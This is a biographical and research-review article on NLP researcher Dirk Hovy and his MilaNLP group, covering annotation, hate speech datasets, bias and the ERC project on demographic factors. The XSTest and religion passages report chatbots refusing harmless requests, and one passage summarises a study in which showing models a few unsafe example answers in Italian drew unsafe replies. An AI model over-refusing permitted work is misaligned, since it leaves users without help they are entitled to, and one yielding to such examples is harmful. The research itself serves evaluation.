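# Dirk Hovy: career, research group and views on language technology

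## From linguistics to computer science: Marburg, Los Angeles and Copenhagen, 2001–2018

Dirk Hovy is a German computer scientist who studies how language models treat different groups of people. He trained as a linguist, earned his doctorate at the University of Southern California, and worked at the University of Copenhagen from 2013 to 2018. He is now a professor and dean at Bocconi University in Milan, where he and Debora Nozza lead the research group MilaNLP.

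Hovy works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that develops programs to analyse or produce human language. Its best-known product is the language model, a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Large language models underlie today's chatbots. Much of the field also depends on annotation, in which people attach labels such as "hateful" or "positive" to texts, and researchers use these labels to train and test programs. Both the texts and the labels come from particular people, and the way people write varies with demographic factors such as age, gender and social class. A program trained on little writing by teenagers may therefore work badly for them. Systematic differences in how well or how fairly a system treats different groups are called demographic bias. This bias matters most when programs make decisions about people, for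 instance by choosing which posts a website removes. Hovy also works in computational social science, which studies society through computer analysis of large collections of data, including text, and can use variation in how people write as evidence.

In 2020 Hovy won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), a competitive award, usually for five years, for researchers early in their independent careers. The project was based on the claim that language technology improves when it uses information about who is speaking. The idea goes back to his years in Copenhagen, and his papers from that time contain evidence both for and against it.

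### Dialects, then computers

Hovy studied German and English linguistics and linguistic engineering at Marburg University from 2001 to 2006, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* of May 2024. His Magister thesis, under Jürgen-Erich Schmidt, dealt with language change in the metropolitan area. From 2003 he also worked as a research assistant at the Deutscher Sprachatlas, Marburg's centre for research on German dialects, where he digitised dialect maps and recordings. Dialectologists assume that speakers of one language do not all speak it alike, a premise Hovy returned to some years later in his computer science work.

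He spent 2007 and 2008 on computational linguistics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. During this time he was also a visiting assistant at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He returned to ISI in 2008 for a doctorate under Jerry R. Hobbs, which he finished in 2013.

The thesis is titled *Learning Semantic Types and Relations from Text*. In the sentence "Marie Curie worked in Paris", "person" and "city" are semantic types and "worked in" is a relation between them. Programs that answer questions need such knowledge, and Hovy wanted a program to learn it from text instead of having experts list the types and relations by hand. His other papers of the period pursue the same goal. The bibliography dblp, under *Dirk Hovy*, lists *Unsupervised Discovery of Domain-Specific Knowledge from Text* (2011), where "unsupervised" means that the program learns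 without human labels, and a 2014 paper on how well a program can learn entity types that people can interpret. None of these titles mentions the people who wrote the text.

In the summer of 2011 he interned in the DeepQA group at IBM Research, which built the quiz-playing computer Watson. He wrote a component that links events to times, so that a system can reason about when something happened. In 2012 he and four co-authors published a paper on linking events to timestamps.

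Dirk Hovy wrote several of his papers from these years with Eduard Hovy, another researcher, who was at Carnegie Mellon University by 2013. The two are easy to confuse. Stephen Tratz, for example, wrote a paper on prepositions with Dirk Hovy in 2009 and one on compound nouns with Eduard Hovy in 2010.

### MACE: how far to trust an annotator

By 2013 NLP researchers were buying much of their annotation on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Some workers raise their earnings by clicking without reading. Researchers usually ask several people about each item and take the majority's answer, but this fails if enough of them always click the first option. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed weighting each annotator's answers by reliability. The program, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation),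 estimates that reliability and the correct labels together, without an answer key.

In the model, every item has one true label, and all labels are equally likely before anyone votes. An annotator gives the true label with probability θ and otherwise guesses, which may still produce the right label by luck. The guesses follow a personal habit that does not depend on the item, such as always picking the first option or picking at random.

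Suppose there are two labels, yes and no, and guessers choose evenly between them. An annotator is then right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2. One annotator with θ = 0.9 says yes and two with θ = 0.2 say no, so their probabilities of being right are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6. The probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the true answer is yes, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is no. The odds for yes are therefore 0.152/0.018 ≈ 8.4, or about 89%, although the majority said no. Eight of the weaker annotators would all have to say no to outweigh the good one.

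Nobody knows θ beforehand, so MACE starts from random values and computes how probable each label is under them. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate every annotator's θ and guessing habit, and repeats these two steps fifty times. It does all of this from a hundred random starting points and keeps the solution that makes the observed votes most probable. A second version also assumes that most annotators either try properly or hardly try at all.

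Hovy and colleagues tested the program on three existing sets of Mechanical Turk labels that also had expert answers. The last column below gives the second version's accuracy after excluding the tenth of the items with the least certain answers.

| Task | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | MACE | MACE, surest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
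| Which event came first? | 462 | 76 | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Which sense does a word have? | 177 | 34 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With ordinary annotators, MACE improved modestly on voting, by three points on the first task, or about 24 of 800 items. It was more clearly useful for judging the annotators. In the second version, θ correlated at 0.90 or better with the share of items each person got right, while a simple measure of how often a person agreed with the others correlated at 0.73 to 0.81. In artificial pools of twenty annotators, most of them careless, MACE also needed fewer good annotators than voting did to recover the right labels.

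MACE assumes that annotators who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues admitted was unrealistic. More fundamentally, it assumes that a right answer exists. This does little harm when annotators judge which of two events came first, but it is a bigger problem when they judge whether a remark is sexist, because two careful people may disagree and MACE can only attribute the difference to guessing.

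Hovy's later work has moved a long way from that position. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, found that annotators give inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four tasks. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which he also co-wrote, treats annotator disagreement as information worth predicting. It compared 60 set-ups and found that one popular way of training models to reason, which rewards answers that a program can check, makes them worse at predicting disagreement.

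### Copenhagen and the best-paper awards

Hovy moved to the University of Copenhagen in 2013 as a postdoctoral researcher in LOWLANDS, an ERC-funded project led by Anders Søgaard on languages and kinds of text with little annotated material. *If all you have is a bit of the Bible*, a paper he wrote there with Željko Agić and Søgaard, refers in its title to one of the few texts that exist in very many languages. Søgaard and Barbara Plank were his constant collaborators, and Anders Johannsen and Héctor Martínez Alonso co-wrote many of the papers.

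His CV lists three best-paper awards from this time without naming the papers. In each case dblp has only one paper of his at the venue, which settles the matter:

- At the 2014 conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, the best long paper out of 79 was *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, by Plank, Hovy and Søgaard.
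- At *SEM 2014, a conference on meaning in language, the best long paper out of 23 was *More or less supervised supersense tagging of Twitter*, by Johannsen, Hovy, Martínez Alonso, Plank and Søgaard.
- At the 2015 Workshop on Noisy User-generated Text, the best of 26 papers was *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, by Anna Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard.

The first of these already departs from MACE. A part-of-speech tagger marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and even trained linguists disagree about some words. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard changed how a tagger is penalized for errors in training, so that the penalty for confusing two categories is smaller if human annotators often confuse them too. Hovy returned to dialects in the 2015 winner.

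### Author age and grammatical tagging

Also in 2015, Hovy and Søgaard published *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*. English taggers were then trained mostly on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, and German ones on articles from the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. The articles were more than twenty years old, and the two newspapers' readers were on average 55 and 47 years old, respectively. Hovy and Søgaard suspected that these taggers would be more accurate on text by older writers.

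To find out, they needed text by people of known age. The review site Trustpilot provided it, because many of its users state their age, gender and location; with Johannsen, the two had described such sites as a resource for sociolinguistics in another paper that year. They compared the accuracy of taggers on reviews by younger and older people while holding gender and region constant. In both languages the taggers did better on the older writers. (Hovy's CV has the word "negatively" in the title, which would reverse the finding.)

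Hovy and Søgaard found that the cause of the gap between age groups went beyond unfamiliar words such as slang, which suggests that the groups also build their sentences differently. A longer word list would therefore not close the gap. The newspaper explanation is less certain, because the age of a newspaper's readers is only a proxy for the language of its journalists, and the age of the articles themselves could produce much the same effect.

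Hardly anyone now builds a language system around a tagger trained on old newspapers, so the result itself is of historical interest. The concern behind it now applies to large language models, which learn from far more varied text. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, including Hovy, gave four models unfinished Reddit and YouTube posts by people of different social standing and compared the completions with the originals on 94 measures of style. The models adjusted their style only slightly and imitated the upper groups better, so more data has evidently not removed the difference between groups.

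A gap in accuracy shows that groups differ, but not that telling a program about the author would help. Hovy tested that idea in a separate 2015 paper on demographic factors in classification, the forerunner of the ERC project. A year later he got a less encouraging result.

### Hate speech on Twitter, and the critics of the dataset

Copenhagen made Hovy an associate professor in 2016, and that year he and Shannon Spruit published a paper on the social impact of NLP. He also worked with Zeerak Waseem (now Zeerak Talat), then a student at the university and now a researcher at Edinburgh. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) set out to build a collection of labelled tweets that others could use to train programs to detect hate speech.

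They searched Twitter for seventeen terms over two months, retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them. They wrote eleven criteria for the labelling, drawing partly on critical race theory. A tweet counts as offensive if, for example, it uses a racial or sexist slur, seeks to silence a minority, or attacks a minority with a straw man. They labelled 3,383 tweets by 613 users as sexist, 1,972 tweets by 9 users as racist, and 11,559 tweets as neither.

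Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, and an outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, checked their labels. Agreement was high, at 0.84 out of a maximum of 1 after correcting for chance. Of the disagreements, 85% concerned sexism. Many tweets came from viewers of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. The reviewer disagreed with Waseem and Hovy's decision to label one of these tweets, a complaint about horrible lemon tarts, as sexist.

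They then trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and measured it by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. It scored 64.58 out of 100 using whole words as clues and 73.89 using sequences of up to four letters. Adding the author's gender raised the second score to 73.93, a difference well within chance, and adding location as well lowered it to 73.62. Information about the author therefore barely helped, but the test was weak because Waseem and Hovy had to infer gender from names and profiles and could do so for only about half of the users.

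The dataset became the most widely used of its kind, but in 2019 three groups of researchers showed how misleading it could be. The first problem came from the search terms. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words that most strongly marked a tweet in the dataset as abusive, because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sport. They trained a classifier on the data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It classified 70% of them as abusive, but on inspection at most 5% were. When they removed 25 such topic words, the classifier's F1 on the original data fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

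Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to recognise the style of three users. The 2016 paper had reported that the racist tweets came from nine users and had mentioned a small and prolific group, but its figure of 613 users for the sexist tweets suggested that they were more evenly spread across users than they were.

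In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete showed how much this had inflated the scores of later systems. They re-ran two systems that had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94. Part of the drop they found came from mistakes in how the systems' developers had handled their training data, not from the dataset itself. After they corrected those mistakes, the scores fell below 80. When they tested the systems on tweets by users absent from the training data, the scores fell below 44.

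The third objection is that such a system may be biased against people it is meant to protect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and applied it to tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English. It labelled 8.3% of the African-American English tweets sexist, against 4.8% of the others, a ratio of 1.7. They had no independent labels for these tweets, so some of the gap could be real, but they saw no reason to expect a real difference. All five datasets they examined showed some such bias, and for hate speech in a dataset that Davidson had helped to build, the ratio was 2.6. Hovy had himself worked on African-American English, publishing a tagger for it with Jørgensen and Søgaard in the same year that his dataset with Waseem appeared.

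Waseem had begun revising the data almost at once. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had feminist and anti-racist activists relabel part of it and add new tweets, and found that classifiers trained on these expert labels did better than those trained on amateur ones. The dialect problem remained in the new version, where Davidson and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.0 for sexism. Wiegand and colleagues recommended testing every classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, but this does not account for changes in hate speech over time. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on evolving hate speech and found that results on fixed test sets diverge from those on time-sensitive tests. Tweets from the mid-2010s are therefore a poor guide to how well a present-day model detects hate speech.

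In 2026 the ACL nevertheless gave the paper one of its Test-of-Time awards, for lasting impact on the field. The University of Edinburgh, in *Informatics research recognised with two ACL Test of Time Awards* (2026), credits it with helping to bring hate speech detection into NLP. Wiegand and colleagues had earlier remarked that they could trace the dataset's faults only because Waseem and Hovy had documented so carefully how they made it.

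## Bocconi University and the MilaNLP group, 2018 to the present

Hovy left Copenhagen in 2018 for Bocconi University in Milan, which is best known for economics, management and law. He joined the Marketing department as a tenured associate professor. Computational linguistics is useful in marketing because companies want to know what customers mean in their reviews and posts. According to Hovy's CV, he taught social media marketing with Gaia Rubera in his first two years and added a course on NLP in 2019. Since 2018 he has also been scientific director of Data and Marketing Insights, one of Bocconi's research units.

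In 2021 he sat on the founding committee of a Computing Sciences department. He moved to the department in 2022, still as an associate professor, and became a full professor in 2023.

His professional service in these years was largely about ethics. He was a founding member of the ACL's Professional Conduct Committee (2018–2022) and of its Ethics Committee (2021–2024). In 2022 he was editor in chief for ethics reviews at ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, and in 2023 he was ethics chair of the ACL's annual meeting.

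Bocconi's rector, Francesco Billari, began a second term in 2024 and appointed Hovy Dean for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence until 2027. Some of Bocconi's twelve deans run a school, but Hovy has a portfolio in the rector's team. He is responsible for developing digital, computational and AI initiatives in services and teaching (Bocconi University, 2024), while a separate dean is responsible for research. He also heads the university's Artificial Intelligence Committee, whose task is to promote new projects that fit the university's strategic plan. In June 2025, Bocconi gave all faculty, staff and students access to OpenAI's tools. Times Higher Education still listed Hovy as dean in April 2026.

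### MilaNLP and its people

Hovy does most of his research with MilaNLP, which works on NLP, machine learning and computational social science. Debora Nozza came to Bocconi in February 2020 as a research fellow under his supervision, to work on his ERC project, INTEGRATOR. Former members still tend to call MilaNLP Hovy's lab, but on his homepage he names Nozza as joint leader.

Postdoctoral researchers on project funding do much of the group's research. By May 2024 Hovy had supervised only one doctoral student to completion, Serena Pugliese, but more than thirty master's students. MilaNLP's advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher* offers two posts starting in 2026, with two-year renewable contracts at €55,500 a year before tax, no teaching duties and no requirement to know Italian. Research topics vary a good deal. According to the biographies on MilaNLP's website, Donya Rooein works on language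 technology for education, while Emanuele Moscato applies models inspired by NLP to statistical physics and bioinformatics. On Fridays the group usually invites an outside speaker to its "Coding Aperitivo", a seminar with drinks.

Of Hovy's six main collaborators at Bocconi, only Nozza has stayed. She took her doctorate at the University of Milano-Bicocca and works mainly on detecting hate speech in several languages. In 2021 she, Hovy and Federico Bianchi published HONEST, a measure of how often language models complete sentences in hurtful ways. According to her CV, she became an assistant professor in September 2022. She has since won her own ERC Starting Grant for PERSONAE, a project on personalized NLP.

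Giuseppe Attanasio was a postdoc at Bocconi from January 2022 to February 2024 and worked on making models fairer. Hate speech classifiers often react to single words, such as the name of a group, much as classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets reacted to "football". One remedy is to list words for the classifier to discount, but someone has to think of them all. In 2022 Attanasio, Nozza, Hovy and Elena Baralis published a training method that needs no list. After leaving Bocconi, Attanasio went to the Instituto de Telecomunicações in Lisbon, according to Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers. He still works with Nozza on TOLD, a project in which annotators speak their judgements so that the data also capture what is subjective in those judgements.

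Bianchi's best-known work with Hovy is on topic models, programs that find the themes in a large collection of texts from the words that occur together. In 2021 Bianchi, Silvia Terragni and Hovy showed that these themes are more coherent if the program also uses a language model's representation of each text. This work is more a tool for social scientists than a study of bias, and Hovy has also written two textbooks for them on text analysis in Python. Bianchi moved to Stanford University, where dblp lists him.

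Anne Lauscher came from the University of Mannheim and worked on the central question of the ERC project, how to introduce demographic factors into language processing. In 2023 she, Nozza, Hovy and two co-authors reported that commercial translation programs fail to handle newly coined pronouns, which some people use instead of "he" or "she". She is now a professor of data science at the University of Hamburg, according to *Anne Lauscher* (IT:U).

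Paul Röttger finished a doctorate on hate speech detection at Oxford in 2023. He had also co-founded Rewire, a company that built AI for online safety, which ActiveFence bought in March of that year. At Bocconi he turned to the values and safety of large language models. He led the two main studies described below, one on models that refuse harmless requests and one on political questionnaires. He was still at MilaNLP in the autumn of 2025 and has since become a departmental lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the University of Oxford.

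Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco, whose doctorate at the University of Jaén was also on hate speech, worked in Milan on emotions and harmful language. She is now an assistant professor at Leiden University.

### Grants outside the ERC

Apart from ERC funding, Hovy's CV of May 2024 lists the following research grants from his Bocconi years. A principal investigator (PI) is the researcher responsible for a grant, and co-PIs share that responsibility.

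| Year | Grant | Subject | Hovy's role | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Twitter Health Metrics | Echo chambers, incivility and intolerance on Twitter | co-PI | $1.3 million, of which €190,000 for Hovy |
| 2018 | Bocconi Marketing department | Faculty research | PI | €10,000 |
| 2019 | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, MiMac | Parties' promises in election campaigns | co-PI | €1.1 million, of which €248,000 for Hovy |
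| 2021 | Google | Research grant | PI | $40,000, plus $12,500 in cloud credits |
| 2022 | Italian research ministry, INDOMITA | Hate speech in Italian online media | PI | €288,000 |
| 2022 | Fondazione Cariplo, MENTALISM | Inequality, measured through social media | co-PI | Not given |
| 2023 | Google | Research grant | PI | $70,000 |

Excluding MENTALISM, Hovy's own share comes to €736,000 and $110,000 in cash, a little over half of what the ERC gave him for one project. The two largest grants in the table were shared, so their totals show little about how much money reached Milan.

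INDOMITA is the closest of these projects to the ERC project. Its full name in MilaNLP's *Projects* includes the phrase "demographically-aware", so it applies the idea that information about people helps with detection, a task on which Hovy had found almost no benefit in 2016. On MENTALISM, a computational social science project, postdoc Lorenzo Lupo combined text analysis with survey data to track inequality.

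### SALMON: social awareness as part of training

Hovy's newest project is SALMON ("Social Awareness for better Large Language Model Learning"). He is its principal investigator, and the Tech Europe Foundation funds it. Bocconi's delegate to the foundation is also its vice president.

Language models first learn to predict words, a stage called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune them, for instance on examples of instructions and good answers, and most of their polite behavior comes from this second stage. MilaNLP's *SALMON* argues that models should acquire social awareness during pre-training instead, because fine-tuning only approximates it after the fact. Models still have trouble with moral values and delicate situations, or what the group calls "reading the room", although companies already offer them for education, mental health support and business negotiations across cultures.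 The group wants to pre-train models in interactive environments where they have to interpret social cues and cultural norms.

Some evidence supports the diagnosis. In a November 2025 study, the group tested nine large language models on implicit misogyny, meaning hostility to women expressed without openly hostile words, in English and Italian. According to a summary that Hovy (2025) shared on Bluesky, all nine did badly, and they did worse the more social knowledge a message required.

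MilaNLP holds that models cannot learn true social awareness from text alone, which is a much stronger claim than the finding that current models lack it. Interaction does not solve the problem by itself either. A model that practises programming gets a clear signal because the program either runs or does not, but people disagree about whether a remark was tactful, so somebody must decide which reaction to reward. In Hovy's later work on annotation, rewarding checkable answers made models worse at predicting disagreement, which is a reason for concern here. The group has made a small start with ContingentChat, in which a "teacher" helps a model trained on only 100 million words to give replies that fit the conversation. The SALMON project is still young, as its postdoc could begin in March 2026 at the earliest.

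### XSTest: refusing harmless requests

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse safe ones too. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because the question contains the word "kill". Röttger, Attanasio, Bianchi, Hovy and two co-authors built XSTest, published in 2024, to measure this problem, which they called exaggerated safety.

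The test contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, like the Python question. Others use violent figures of speech, or ask about historical events or the private lives of fictional characters. A well-adjusted model should answer all of them. Another 200 prompts resemble the safe ones but are unsafe, and most models should refuse these. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

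Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright when it ran with Meta's standing instructions, and fewer without them. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer. A model from the French company Mistral answered nearly all the safe prompts, but also some of the unsafe ones. Röttger and his co-authors suspected that the overcautious models had learned to react to particular words instead of the meaning of a request.

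Those models are now out of date, and a public list of 250 short questions is easy to train on, so a good score today is weaker evidence than it was then. The same fault appeared in *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), in which Plaza-del-Arco, Hovy and three co-authors asked language models what emotions followers of different religions would feel. The models gave fairly nuanced answers for the major religions of the United States and Europe and stereotyped ones for Hinduism and Buddhism. They refused much more often when asked about Judaism and Islam. Such refusals are unhelpful, and they also imply that merely mentioning some people is dangerous.

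*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested whether a model's refusals depend on who the user appears to be. The group gave models personas, which are descriptions of a person with certain social traits, and counted false refusals. The choice of model and the type of task mattered most, and personas mattered less than one might expect. The results supported XSTest's finding that models refuse harmless requests, but single words explain only part of this behavior.

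Overcautious models can still be misused. Fabio Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger showed in *Compromesso!* (2024) that a user could get unsafe answers in Italian from four families of models by first showing the models examples of such answers. A few examples were enough, and the behaviour got rapidly worse as the number of examples grew.

### Does a questionnaire reveal a model's opinions?

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which Röttger and Hovy wrote with Valentin Hofmann, Valentina Pyatkin and three others, examines the then-popular practice of giving language models the Political Compass Test. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Users must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, and the website places them on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian.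 Researchers had used the results to report that a given model was, for example, on the libertarian left.

A chatbot will often decline to choose, or say that the matter is complicated. Most researchers therefore added an instruction that forced it to pick one of the four answers. Röttger, Hovy and their co-authors varied the procedure to see whether the results held:

- They left out the forcing instruction, and the models gave substantively different answers.
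- They forced the choice with differently worded instructions, and the answers changed with the wording.
- They paraphrased the question while keeping its meaning, and the answers changed again.
- They let the models respond freely at length, as they would to an ordinary user, and got yet another set of views.

If a person's answers to a political questionnaire changed with every rewording, one would doubt that it had measured their politics. The title compares such answers to a spinning compass needle, which shows no direction. The study does not show that models are politically neutral. Few people use chatbots to fill in the Political Compass Test, and a model that answers it erratically can still lean one way whenever someone asks it for help with an essay.

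Röttger and others at MilaNLP followed this up with IssueBench, which tests models on writing tasks. For each of 212 political issues, they give a model thousands of realistic requests for help with writing and classify the stance of every text it produces. With so many texts, one erratic answer matters little and a steady tendency becomes visible. In October 2025, Röttger (2025) reported results that included Grok and DeepSeek. When writing about Chinese politics, Grok resembled other Western models, while DeepSeek was closer to Qwen, which is also Chinese. This pattern would be hard to explain if models had no consistent leanings. Models therefore do seem to have political bias that can be measured, although the 2024 criticism of questionnaires still stands.

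### General chair of EMNLP 2025

Röttger presented IssueBench in November 2025 at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the field's main meetings. Hovy was the general chair, a much larger job than helping with local organisation in 2017. The general chair leads the organising committee, but the programme chairs choose the papers. Hovy's welcome message opens the official proceedings, *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025).

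The thirtieth EMNLP took place in Suzhou, China, from 4 to 9 November. The first had accepted 14 papers. This one accepted 1,811 of 8,174 submissions (22%) for the main conference and another 1,417 for Findings, a series for sound papers that do not make the main programme. The special theme, NLP's connections with other disciplines, suited the background of Hovy, the general chair, who had spent four years in a marketing department.

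This growth had strained peer review. The review round that handled most of the submissions had 13,048 reviewers, yet more than half the papers lacked at least one review at the deadline. The organisers introduced a rule that the conference would reject the papers of anyone who had at least three papers to review, delivered no reviews despite reminders and gave no notice of a delay or emergency. Only 69 people met these criteria. In his message Hovy thanked the programme chairs for tackling missing reviewers, rising submissions and a newer problem, AI-written text.

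## The ERC grant and its central claim: does it help a model to know who is speaking?

In September 2020 Hovy won an ERC Starting Grant for a project called INTEGRATOR. The European Union contributed €1,498,937, according to *Incorporating Demographic Factors into Natural Language Processing Models*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Hovy planned to hire three postdoctoral researchers over five years and to work with sociolinguists, demographers and philosophers. The third reporting period ran from March 2024 to August 2025. If every period lasted eighteen months, the project began in March 2021 and its five years ended in early 2026.

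In Bocconi University's *Dirk Hovy wins an ERC Starting Grant* (2020), Hovy argued that language systems that ignore demographic factors cannot reach human-like performance and put underrepresented groups at a disadvantage. For example, systems of the time missed that teenagers use "sick" as praise. A smart assistant used the same words to explain to a five-year-old and to a scientist why it gets dark in the evening.

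These two claims need different evidence, and Hovy's plan covered both. He wanted to find out which demographic factors affect which systems, to classify and measure bias, and to collect new data. He would use this work to build what CORDIS calls "demographically aware input representations", numerical encodings of a text that take its author into account. He planned to use transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for another, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

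### The 2015 experiment

Hovy had tested the claim about performance five years earlier. For *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, Hovy (2015) used Trustpilot reviews from Britain, Denmark, France, Germany and the United States. (These covered four languages, including two varieties of English, although the abstract mentions five.) He compared men with women, and people under 35 with people over 45.

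The programs had three tasks: to decide whether a review was positive, neutral or negative, to assign it to one of five product categories, and to guess the author's age group given their gender, or their gender given their age group.

Hovy represented words as embeddings, lists of 100 numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. He trained one set of embeddings on men's reviews, one on women's and one on an equal mixture, all on the same amount of text. A word could therefore have different neighbours in the men's set and the women's set. For each position in the list, he computed the minimum, maximum and mean across the words in a review, and the values one standard deviation above and below the mean. A simple classifier learned from the resulting 500 numbers per review.

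In the "agnostic" set-up, Hovy trained one classifier on reviews by both men and women and used it for all reviews. In the "aware" set-up, he trained a separate classifier for each gender and used it only on that gender's reviews. He did the same for age groups. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five countries.

| Known trait | Task | Agnostic | Aware | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 0.24 |
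| Gender | Product category | 55.95 | 56.43 | 0.48 |
| Gender | Author's age group | 59.15 | 59.53 | 0.38 |
| Age | Sentiment | 55.89 | 56.44 | 0.55 |
| Age | Product category | 53.22 | 53.26 | 0.04 |
| Age | Author's gender | 57.05 | 57.59 | 0.54 |

Hovy called the improvements small but consistent, though the results support "small" more clearly than "consistent". The aware classifiers did better in 23 of the 30 comparisons across countries and tasks, but only eight of these gains were statistically significant, and one of the seven losses was significant too. Adding the author's age raised the score for product categories by 1.48 points in Britain and lowered it by 1.50 in Germany.

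Women on Trustpilot mostly reviewed different products from men and gave somewhat better ratings, so a program given the author's gender could score higher simply by guessing "pets" more often for women. Hovy balanced the data to rule this out, because he wanted to show a gain from differences in language. That gain was about half a point at best.

### Four origins of bias

The claim about disadvantage needed a clearer definition of bias. In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) proposed two. Let Y be the right answer, Ŷ the program's prediction and A a trait such as age. An error disparity exists if the error, |Y − Ŷ|, tends to be larger for some values of A than for others. An outcome disparity exists if the predictions for a group differ from an ideal distribution, P(Y|A).

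Somebody has to choose that ideal. If a program usually calls computer scientists "he", one researcher may compare how often it does so with the actual share of men in the profession, and another with an equal split. Shah and his co-authors left the choice to the user of their framework and concluded that a model is biased only in relation to a particular application.

They traced the disparities to four points in the making of a system:

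- Selection bias arises when the training texts come from the wrong people. Their example is the grammatical tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*.
- Label bias arises when annotators make more mistakes about one group. People who label hate speech do so with posts by Black users, because they overlook the norms of those users' speech.
- Overamplification happens during learning. In one collection of images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time.
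- Semantic bias sits in the embeddings, which may for instance link "doctor" more closely to "he" than to "she".

The framework also shows how limited a remedy demographic information can be. It can help only if the training data cover the author's group well and label its writing correctly. A program trained on wrong labels for Black users' posts will repeat the mistakes even if it is given information about who wrote them. One trained on hardly any writing by teenagers cannot do much with the information that an author is fifteen. In the kitchen example, the model already relies too heavily on gender.

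### The same tasks with newer models

By the time INTEGRATOR started, NLP researchers had largely replaced embeddings like those of 2015 with pre-trained language models. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2023), Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, including Hovy, therefore repeated the 2015 experiment on the same reviews and tasks with BERT, a model that learns language by filling in hidden words.

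They took a version of BERT that covers 104 languages and trained it further on Trustpilot reviews. They trained it to predict both hidden words and the author's gender or age group, so that it would associate ways of writing with groups of people. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same reviews without the demographic task. They then repeated the experiment with a separate BERT for each language.

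The table shows average F1 scores on reviews from both groups. Hung and colleagues used two versions of the demographic task. The last column gives the better of the two results, a choice that favours Hovy's claim.

| Starting model | Trait and task | No further training | Reviews only | Reviews and author's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Gender, sentiment | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | Gender, category | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
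| Multilingual | Age, sentiment | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Multilingual | Age, category | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| One language | Gender, sentiment | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| One language | Gender, category | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| One language | Age, sentiment | 61.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| One language | Age, category | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.5 |

Most of the gain between the first and last columns of scores comes from training on more reviews rather than from the demographic task, as the middle column shows. For age, the single-language models did better without that task. Hung and colleagues also trained the multilingual model on social media posts and blogs whose authors' gender or age they knew. It did worse on the reviews than the model trained on Trustpilot, which again suggests that the kind of text is the main cause.

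They are slightly inconsistent in their summary, writing in one passage that training on gender generally helps while training on age does not, but concluding that the demographic effect is negligible. Training on gender added 0.6 points for sentiment with both kinds of model, more than the 0.24 points in 2015, but the gain was not statistically significant with the single-language models.

This does not refute the 2015 paper. Hovy trained all his embeddings on the same amount of text from the same website, so extra text cannot explain his gains. He also sent each review to the classifier for its author's group, whereas Hung and colleagues tried to build knowledge about groups into a single model. They found that this adds almost nothing to a capable model.

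One possible reason is that such models can already infer something about authors from the text. Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used probing to test this in *SocioProbe*, another INTEGRATOR paper. They froze a language model and trained a small classifier to predict the author's gender or age from the model's internal representation of a text. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains that information.

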